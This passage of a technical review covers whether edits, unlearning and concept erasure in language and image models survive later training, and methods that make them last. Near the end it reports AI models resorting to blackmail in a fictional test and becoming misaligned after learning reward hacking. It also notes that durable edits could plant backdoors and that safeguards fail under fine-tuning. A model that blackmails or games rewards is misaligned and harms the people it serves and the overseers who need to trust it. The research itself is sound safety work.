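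With these changes, LocFT-BF worked at much larger scales. Yang and colleagues wrote 100,000 zsRE facts into a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights, and 99.8% of the edits worked. Accuracy on paraphrases was only 57.6%, so the model often failed when a question was reworded. General ability fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.5%.

### Why joint training doesn't test retention

The 99.8% result shows that a small part of a large model can hold 100,000 new facts at once, but not how long they would last if training on them stopped. The old facts survive because each pass through the data trains the model on them again. If its recall of a fact has weakened, the loss on that fact rises and training corrects the error.

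For facts that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose fine-tuning again on the full collection, either after each new fact or after several. This is practical for someone who has kept all the old edits. They measured 0.27 seconds per fact for 3,000 edits to Llama 3, and at that rate fine-tuning on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours. The method doesn't protect the old edits if the next person to train the model doesn't have a list of them.

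The experiment in which Llama 3 learned one fact at a time is closer to a retention test, because the model never trained on old facts again. Nearly half of the first 200 edits had failed after 800 more. Facts learned by cycling might last longer, but measuring this would require training the model on one large set until it had learned it, then on another without returning to the first.

The comparison with other editing methods has the same problem. AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit are designed to add new batches of edits without retraining on the old ones. LocFT-BF does retrain on them, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

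### Undoing an edit on purpose

Sometimes people make a later edit to undo an earlier one. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) changed CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then changed them back with the same editing method rather than by restoring saved weights. They reset the model after each cycle of edit and reversal.

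Reversing an edit made the original answer more probable than the false one again in at least 98.9% of cases, whether the method was ROME, MEMIT or fine-tuning. But the model had not necessarily returned to its original state. In Meng and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer for only about 78% of prompts, compared with 99.9% after a ROME edit and its reversal. The reverse edit had apparently added facts that the model had lacked.

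This happens because the reverse edit uses any value that makes the true answer probable, which may not be the value the layer originally returned. A single ROME edit can be reversed exactly if the editor has saved the layer's old output for the subject's key. Applying the formula with that output as the target subtracts exactly what the first edit added.

Fine-tuning left a clearer trace. Editing GPT-J by fine-tuning cut its score on related subjects to 10.2%, and the reverse edit raised it to 99.3%, compared with about 84% after reversing a ROME or MEMIT edit. The high score is probably a side effect of CounterFact's design. The old answer is also right for the related subjects, so a reverse edit that makes the model give that answer too readily raises the score.

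Caddeo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-J, fine-tuning typically raised perplexity by 2%, and the reverse edit raised it further, to 8% above its original level. With MEMIT, perplexity never ended more than 0.5% above the original.

ROME usually changed perplexity just as little, but in four of 1,000 cases it made the model collapse, and the reverse edit did not repair it. The same four facts caused this in both models. Two were about twin cities and two about where a place is, and Caddeo and colleagues suggest that such facts have unusually many links to other facts. All four prompts also begin with a one-word subject, such as "Chicago" or "Moscow". ROME calculates the key from versions of the prompt with other text in front, so its key may be a poor match when the subject comes first.

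Each trial tested only one edit or batch, reversed immediately afterward. If other edits follow before the reversal, even subtracting the saved ROME update would not fully undo its effects, because the editor calculated the later updates for a model that still contained it.

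## Does a capability that was cut out come back with more training?

Ordinary training can restore something that an editor removed, even when nobody is trying to restore it, as they would be with a reverse edit. A false fact that an editor inserts doesn't help a model predict ordinary text, so training doesn't reinforce it. But a removed capability may have helped with prediction. If it did, removing it raises the loss, and training pushes the weights towards anything that performs the same function.

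Training can rebuild the capability without using the deleted weights. In the two-weight network, training made up for a deleted weight partly by raising the other one. A language model also has related features that training can build on, such as neurons that respond to nationalities when the neurons for place names have been deleted. If nothing in the later training data requires the capability, we expect a complete deletion to last.

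### Retraining after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small language models that they had fine-tuned to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. To remove the concept of location, they ranked all of a model's neurons by how much each neuron's average activity on words for locations differed from its average activity on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the original task.

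The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every name and makes no false identifications.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

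DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance within two epochs. The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did more damage than removing the ones that responded most to locations, so the latter were evidently not the neurons this model needed most. DistilGPT2 also ended with a higher score than it had before the removal, so it had probably not finished learning the task, and some of its apparent recovery was ordinary progress.

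In DistilBERT, the concept reappeared in earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to locations fell from 22% to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Lo and colleagues report a similar shift in DistilGPT2, but their figures for that model conflict. The last layer of the unpruned model has 26% of the responsive neurons in one table and 7% in another.

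The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT's layer 5 originally responded most to a mixed group of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues caution that this similarity between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

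The retraining texts still contained place names with the right labels. The experiment therefore shows that a damaged model can relearn a task from examples, but not whether any of the old knowledge survived the pruning.

### Hidden or gone?

Suppose a network answers question A with g × a and question B with g × b, where g is 1, a is 2 and b is 3. An editor could suppress both answers by lowering g to 0.1, which leaves a and b in place, or delete both answers by setting a and b to zero.

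We now train each network on question A alone, with its old answer, 2, as the target. In the first network, training mostly raises g, and the answer to B rises from 0.3 to about 2.7, close to its old value of 3. In the second network, the answer to B stays at zero. Training never supplied the answer to B, so its return in the first network shows that the network still contained it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the same principle to test unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing certain knowledge. They choose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all of the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the model gets the rest right, it must still have contained those facts after unlearning.

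They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. To measure recovery, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. The questions were multiple choice, which inflates the rate. With four options and an original accuracy of 80%, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31%. But guessing can't explain a rate of 88%, so most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

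The results were different for knowledge from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may really have removed that knowledge. Tests on recently taught facts could therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on pretrained knowledge.

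A low score doesn't prove removal, because the test depends on the facts sharing some means of suppression, like g in the example. Deeb and Roger checked that the test could detect fairly selective hiding. They taught a model the birth years using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them using only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But the test could miss hidden facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network.

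### Erased concepts in image generators

The clearest cases of a capability returning by accident come from image generators. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, which produces an image from a written prompt. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from the model, then fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on 250 images of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned it on images of other things, such as trout and roses. The table shows how often, in percent, the model produced the erased celebrity or object when asked.

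| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

A model can't learn one actor's face from pictures of ten other people, so the erased faces must have survived in the weights. Some methods, such as SalUn on objects, had barely worked, but EraseDiff had removed the celebrities completely and 69% came back. A single fictional character, Iron Man, returned less often. After fine-tuning, he appeared in 10–37% of images with six of the seven methods and in none with UCE.

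UCE is also the method closest to the fact editors. It calculates new weights with a formula and changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It makes a celebrity's name act like a general phrase such as "a celebrity". The first five methods in the table change weights by training, and MACE combines training with a formula. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights after UCE but used LoRA after the other methods, so UCE's result wasn't due to gentler fine-tuning.

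UCE's edit may be durable because it acts mainly on the erased name, and fine-tuning on other names hardly uses the directions that encode that name. This would fit the linear theory, and it would also mean that UCE had only cut the link from the name to the face. UCE worked badly on violence, hate and other unsafe content, which has no single name. The model still produced such images for 65% of the test prompts before any fine-tuning and 67% afterwards.

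Whether an erased concept returns also seems to depend on which weights the method changed. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Van Gogh's style came back after fine-tuning when ESD had changed the weights outside cross-attention, but not when it had changed only cross-attention. The paper attributes this to standard fine-tuning updating the weights outside cross-attention, which can directly reverse the erasure. The protection may not hold when many concepts are erased, because Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the return of erased concepts after ESD increased sharply with the number erased.

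Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a linear image generator, but their formula doesn't establish their conclusion that some of the erased concept inevitably returns if the fine-tuning directions overlap with the concept's own. The formula gives a minimum for how strongly training pulls on the erased directions, set by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps with them least. If fine-tuning uses more directions than the concept occupies, at least one is at right angles to the concept, so the minimum is zero.

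Even a strong pull on the erased weights does not necessarily restore the concept. These generators learn by predicting the noise added to an image. If the original images vary along one direction with a variance of 1, and image and noise are mixed equally, the best weight for predicting the noise is 0.71. Erasure sets this weight to 0. Fine-tuning on images that contain nothing in this direction raises it to 1.41, but the concept does not return, because the model now treats anything in that direction as noise and removes it. The experiments are much better evidence of return than this theory.

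### Forgotten facts in language models

Language models can also regain unlearned knowledge with more training. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods. Most unlearning methods work by training, so this result is only indirect evidence about hand-made deletions.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that how much comes back depends more on the sentence form of the new data than on its topic, which researchers had thought was the deciding factor. They took a Llama 2 model that had been fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then trained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where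 they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions.

Training on the second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning with one method, the second set restored names within a few updates, while the first set restored none, even though its questions could contain the forgotten name. A model could train on "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City" and still not name him when asked for the author born there. Facts edited with ROME also often work in only one direction.

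Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the stock phrase that comes before the name in each answer, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had suppressed this phrase more than the name, so once training on other authors restored the phrase, the forgotten name could follow. When they varied the wording of the questions before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, which supports this explanation.

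They also repeated earlier tests that had seemed to show that the topic of the training text matters. In those tests, models had trained for more steps on the more relevant datasets. With equal steps, and taking each model's best score during training, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text revived Harry Potter answers about as well as text about Harry Potter did. But the score measured overlap with the original model's wording, so part of the rise could have come from familiar phrases rather than facts.

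Internal measurements also suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal signals before and after unlearning in five languages. The signals stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. The model may still retrieve the knowledge and block it near the output, much as fact edits seem to suppress old answers, but similar signals alone can't prove this.

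*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible mathematical explanation of how unlearned knowledge returns. Unlearning makes a model less likely to express the knowledge but may leave the predictions that contain it intact. Training on related text can then strengthen those predictions. The explanation covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, whereas Deeb and Roger found the strongest evidence that unlearning hides knowledge when that knowledge came from pretraining.

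### What does a fast return show?

A capability that comes back faster than a network could learn it from scratch may never have been removed. For example, Jain and colleagues' counting networks regained a hidden skill much faster than a network without that skill could learn it.

The example with a shared factor shows why speed alone is not enough. Train it on question A with a learning rate of 0.01, and count the steps until the answer is within 5% of 2:

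| State at the start | g | a | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer suppressed | 0.1 | 2 | about 30 |
| Answer deleted, shared factor intact | 1 | 0 | about 60 |
| Neither learned yet | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 100 |

The second network has completely lost the answer but still learns it faster than the third, because the shared factor helps. A fast return therefore shows that something useful remained in the network, but this could be either the capability itself or only features that make it easier to learn.

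The fast recovery in Lo and colleagues' experiment is less impressive by this standard. DistilBERT regained most of its score in two epochs, but its original fine-tuning had taken only three. Lo and colleagues didn't run the same retraining on a model that had never learned the task, so the capability may have come back no faster than it was first learned.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes erasing Van Gogh's style with each of six methods, then training on pictures in that style. With five of the six, including UCE, a detector found the style in more than 80% of test images after 100 training steps of one picture each. UCE's erasure had withstood training on other subjects, but the style returned quickly once the training data included it. Here too, we can't tell how much of this was recovery and how much was new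 learning without a comparison model that had never seen a Van Gogh.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows why that comparison matters. It includes image classifiers trained from the start without one class of object. Some became good at recognising that class during the relearning tests, even though they had no knowledge of it to recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests on language models, and recommends that a test put as little new information into the model as possible.

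*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares an unlearned model with a second model trained without the forgotten facts. Both represent a database of facts as vectors. They then receive the same fine-tuning, which contains none of the forgotten facts, so if the unlearned model recovers more of them, the difference must come from what unlearning left behind. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model is rarely practical, and Deeb and Roger's less direct test avoids repeating it by using facts that a model could not have guessed or learned from the retraining data.

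## What makes an edit last, and at what cost?

Some methods make an edit more durable when it is first made. That protection is part of the weights, so it remains in place whoever trains the model next. The other methods protect the edit during later training or reapply it afterwards, so they need the cooperation of whoever does that training and usually a list of the edits.

### Rehearsal

The simplest protection is to mix the edited facts into the later training data. In the two-weight network, training on (1,1) with target 2 lowered the edited output on (1,0) from 3 to 2.5. If the data also include the edited example, (1,0) with target 3, training ends with the weights at (3,−1), which fit both examples.

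An edit recovers slowly if the edited example is rehearsed only rarely. Suppose that example counts for a hundredth as much in the loss as the new one, and the learning rate is 0.1. The output on (1,0) falls almost to 2.5 within ten steps, then takes about 700 more to recover half of what it lost. A short fine-tuning run could end while the edit is still weak.

Yang and colleagues cycle through the whole set of facts, which is the fullest form of rehearsal. Like any form of rehearsal, this requires a stored list of edits.

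### Several wordings of one fact

In a later version of their paper, Wen and Zhang report that edits survive fine-tuning better when the editor uses paraphrases to make them. The key-drift example, in which the subject's key moved from (1,0,0) to (0.8,0,0.6) and the edit lost 20% of its effect, suggests one reason. If a paraphrase had produced the second key at the time of the edit, the editor could have fitted the full change at both keys, and this drift would not have weakened the edit.

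The smallest update that does this applies a share q₁ + q₃/3 of the change to any key (q₁,q₂,q₃). For the Louvre's key, (0.6,0,0.8), that is 87%, compared with 60% for the single-wording edit. An edited fact that tolerates more drift also alters neighbouring facts more, unless the editor protects them separately.

In most language models, only the words before a subject's name can change its key. Paraphrases that change the words after the name must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by producing a value that works for more questions.

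Older work shows that varied wording helps a model learn facts in the first place. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models that trained on several differently worded biographies of each person could more easily answer questions about those people. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), every model tested became more accurate on new facts as the number of paraphrases rose. These results concern learning, and a model may still lose a well-learned fact during further training.

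### Thousands of synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses much more variety. The experimenter describes a world in which a claim is true, has a language model write thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports set in that world, and trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. This has the same purpose as a direct weight edit, but it changes the weights through training.

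In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared training on model-written documents with AlphaEdit and with stating the claim in the prompt. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each claim took 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, whereas AlphaEdit needs only a list of short sentences.

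The documents gave much better results. The models used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept asserting them when another model argued against them. The results were weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, while each claim came with several paragraphs of background. Slocum and colleagues broke this background into single sentences, but giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently improve its results.

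None of these tests trains the model further. They show that a claim can withstand argument, which is different from withstanding gradient descent.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI system that cares strongly about animal welfare, then trained it further on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. Afterwards, the model still gave invented names from the documents a probability of about 95% of being real, compared with 53% for a model trained on ordinary text instead of the documents. The effect on behaviour was weaker. The model scored 46 out of 100 for showing concern for animal welfare, compared with 29 for the model trained on ordinary text and 66 for a model that was taught the same thing after the chat training. Commercial developers do far more of this later training, so the factual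 beliefs might not last as well in their models.

Nutter and colleagues also tested models with 120 billion weights that Cho and colleagues had trained partly on documents describing good values. The table shows the percentage of trials in which a model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. The last column is for a method described below.

| Stage | No value documents | Documents before later training | Stored change added afterwards |
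|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 19 | 0 | – |
| After instruction training | 37 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 32.5 | 0.2 |

Instruction training removed most of the documents' benefit. With 400 trials per model, the remaining 5.5-point difference could be due to chance, but the 12.5-point difference after reinforcement learning probably is not.

A belief that survives further training may still not have its intended effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. Hoping to prevent this wider misbehaviour, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even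 when challenged. But when it then learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37–0.55 across runs compared with 0.25–0.36. An instruction with much the same message, placed in the prompt during reinforcement learning, did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny had more success with documents that linked reward hacking to ethical views the model did not already associate with it. They suggest that documents can create a new association more reliably than override an old one. Their measurements don't show whether the approving belief itself outlasted the reinforcement learning.

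Training on documents can also damage a model considerably. When Nutter and colleagues used documents to implant five false claims in a finished chat model, its average score on general abilities fell from 78.9 to 63.6. Slocum and colleagues' models tended to bring up the implanted topic where it didn't belong. Mixing in ordinary text and starting each document with a special tag reduced this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text also weakens the traces that training leaves inside the model, but affects how far the model accepts the false claim.

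### Penalties on movement

Another approach continues training on new data alone but penalizes changes to the weights that an edit depends on. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017) so that a network could learn several tasks one after another.

Let θ\* be the weights just after the edit and L_edit the loss on the edited facts. If later training moves the weights by a small amount d, this loss changes by about

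g·d + ½dᵀHd

where g is the gradient at θ\* and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The edit has already brought the loss close to a minimum, so g is nearly zero and only the second term matters. But H has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the entries that pair each weight with itself. It estimates each one, Fᵢ, from the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers. Later training then minimises

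L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

In the two-weight network, only the first weight affects the output on (1,0), so F₁ is 1 (on a convenient scale) and F₂ is 0. The total loss is

(w1 + w2 − 2)² + (λ/2)(w1 − 3)²

Both terms are zero at (3,−1), so the second weight makes the whole adjustment and the edit survives intact. In this example the penalty has the same form as the rehearsal loss, so with a small λ the edit again dips first and recovers slowly. The penalty needs only a saved value and an importance for each protected weight, whereas rehearsal needs the edited examples.

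Penalizing changes to both weights equally, as KBANN does, gives a worse result. With λ equal to 1 and a plain squared penalty, training ends at (2.6, −0.4). The output is then 2.6 on the edited input and 2.2 on the new one, both of which are wrong.

Elastic weight consolidation can fail in a similar way because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, ignoring that changes to two weights can cancel out. Suppose the edited fact uses the input (1,1), with a value of 3, and the new example is (1,0) with target 2. The weights (2,1) would fit both. But both weights matter to the edit, so the penalty discourages changing either one, even though equal and opposite changes would preserve the edit. With λ equal to 1, training ends at (2.33,0), and the output is 2.33 on both inputs. Raising λ would save the edit by preventing the network from learning the new example.

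The formula also gives too little importance to the weights behind an edit when the model is confident in the edited answer. If a model is choosing between two answers and gives one of them a probability of p, the importance of each weight is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely but only 0.008 when p is 0.992, the probability of "Apple" after the Windows Mobile edit. To compensate, λ would have to be about 30 times larger.

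### Controlling where training writes

One can also forbid changes to a weight instead of penalizing them. The crudest way is to freeze whole layers. Wen and Zhang note that this leaves the model less room to learn, makes training less efficient, and stops working once every layer contains edits.

Gradient routing is more selective. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each gradient by a mask m(x) that depends on the training example x:

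θ ← θ − α m(x) ⊙ ∇L(θ, x)

The sign ⊙ multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's entry in the mask. If the mask for ordinary examples is (0,1) in the two-weight network, training changes only the second weight and again ends at (3,−1). The error shrinks by 20% a step instead of 40%, because only one weight is changing. Examples about the edited fact could have a different mask, so that the owner can still update that fact.

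Cloud and colleagues mainly wanted to confine a capability to a chosen part of the network so that they could later delete it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common unlearning method. They had to control training from the start and sort the data by topic, although the method tolerated some sorting errors.

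For an edited fact, a mask protects only the chosen weights, so key drift and changes in later layers can still weaken the edit.

### Keeping a copy and writing it in again

An owner can also let the edit fade and repeat it after each round of fine-tuning. *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, describes this as a significant cost, because every fine-tuned model would need editing again. The computation itself can be quick. At the 0.27 seconds per fact that Yang and colleagues measured, writing 1,000 facts into each of 50 models would take less than four hours. Checking each model for side effects and keeping track of models that other people have fine-tuned would probably each take more work.

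Storing facts in an outside memory avoids the problem as long as the system keeps finding the right fact and the model accepts it. However, when Slocum and colleagues put their false claims in the prompt, the models used them but often abandoned them when challenged. A model should be less likely to abandon a true correction, since less of its other knowledge contradicts it, but the researchers didn't test this for facts supplied in a prompt.

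For changes too large to express as a list of facts, Nutter and colleagues store the change itself. They train the early, pretrained model on the documents, record the difference Δ that this makes to its weights, and add Δ to the finished model:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side starts with the pretrained weights, adds the documents' effect and then adds all the changes from post-training. It would equal the result of training in that order if post-training made the same changes with or without the documents.

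Adding a stored change back is harmless only if it lies in directions that the later training doesn't depend on. In the two-weight network, training without an edit ends at (1,1). Adding a stored change of (3,0) gives (4,1), which restores the edit's full effect on (1,0) but raises the output on the training input from 2 to 5. A stored change of (1.5,−1.5) would leave that output at 2.

In practice the results are mixed. The stored change nearly eliminated blackmail, as the last column of the blackmail table shows. In the false-claims experiment, adding a stored change left general abilities at 78.1, almost the original level, but belief in the claims was 82% instead of 93%. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training, and one stored change worked on all the later checkpoints. However, the final chat model scored 42 for the intended behaviour, compared with 57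 for a model trained directly.

A stored change can also have almost no effect at its original strength. One made by training on bad medical advice made only 0.13% of the finished model's answers misaligned, compared with 15% after direct training. Nutter and colleagues had to triple it to get a similar effect. Anyone who relies on this method therefore has to test each new model. It is unclear how long an added change lasts. Nutter and colleagues did not train the models in the blackmail experiment any further after adding the change. They trained some smaller models further, but that training included examples of the intended behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the change would survive training on unrelated data.

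### Training against future training

Developers who publish a model's weights can't add anything back later, so some of them try to make a change resist whatever training follows. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate the attacker. At each step, they fine-tune a temporary copy of the model to recover a dangerous capability, measure how far this succeeded, and adjust the original weights so that the next attempt will succeed less. They also penalise any loss of ordinary abilities. Written for an edited fact, the objective would be

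L_ordinary(θ) + λ × average of L_edit(θ after simulated fine-tuning)

Every update includes a small training run, so the method takes a lot of compute. Tamirisa and colleagues report that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but this applies mainly to attacks like the ones they simulated. Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that such defences can fail when the attacker changes details of the fine-tuning.

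Leaving the capability out from the beginning has worked better. In the filtered-data experiment mentioned earlier, from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The filtering did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before pretraining begins, and the finished model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt.

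Filtering pretraining data keeps a model from learning something, so it isn't a direct way to make an edited fact last. The closest equivalent would be to include the fact in many pretraining texts, but that would give up the speed that makes editing attractive.

### Protection for bad edits

Any method that makes an edit harder to erase also makes a mistaken edit harder to correct. Suppose the owner of the two-weight network decides that the output on (1,0) should be 1 instead of 3. If elastic weight consolidation still protects the old value, training on the correction ends at an output of 1.67 when λ is 1 and 2.67 when λ is 10. The penalty also hinders useful learning whenever fitting new data requires changing the protected weights.

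An owner who notices this can switch the penalty off, because it is part of the training procedure. The same is true of rehearsal, masks and repeated editing. An attacker who plants a false fact can't use any of these methods to protect it, because whoever downloads the model decides how to train it.

Paraphrases, synthetic documents and tamper resistance leave their effect in the weights. They would be the best choice for someone who wants to publish a correction that other people won't undo by accident. An attacker could use them equally well for a backdoor.
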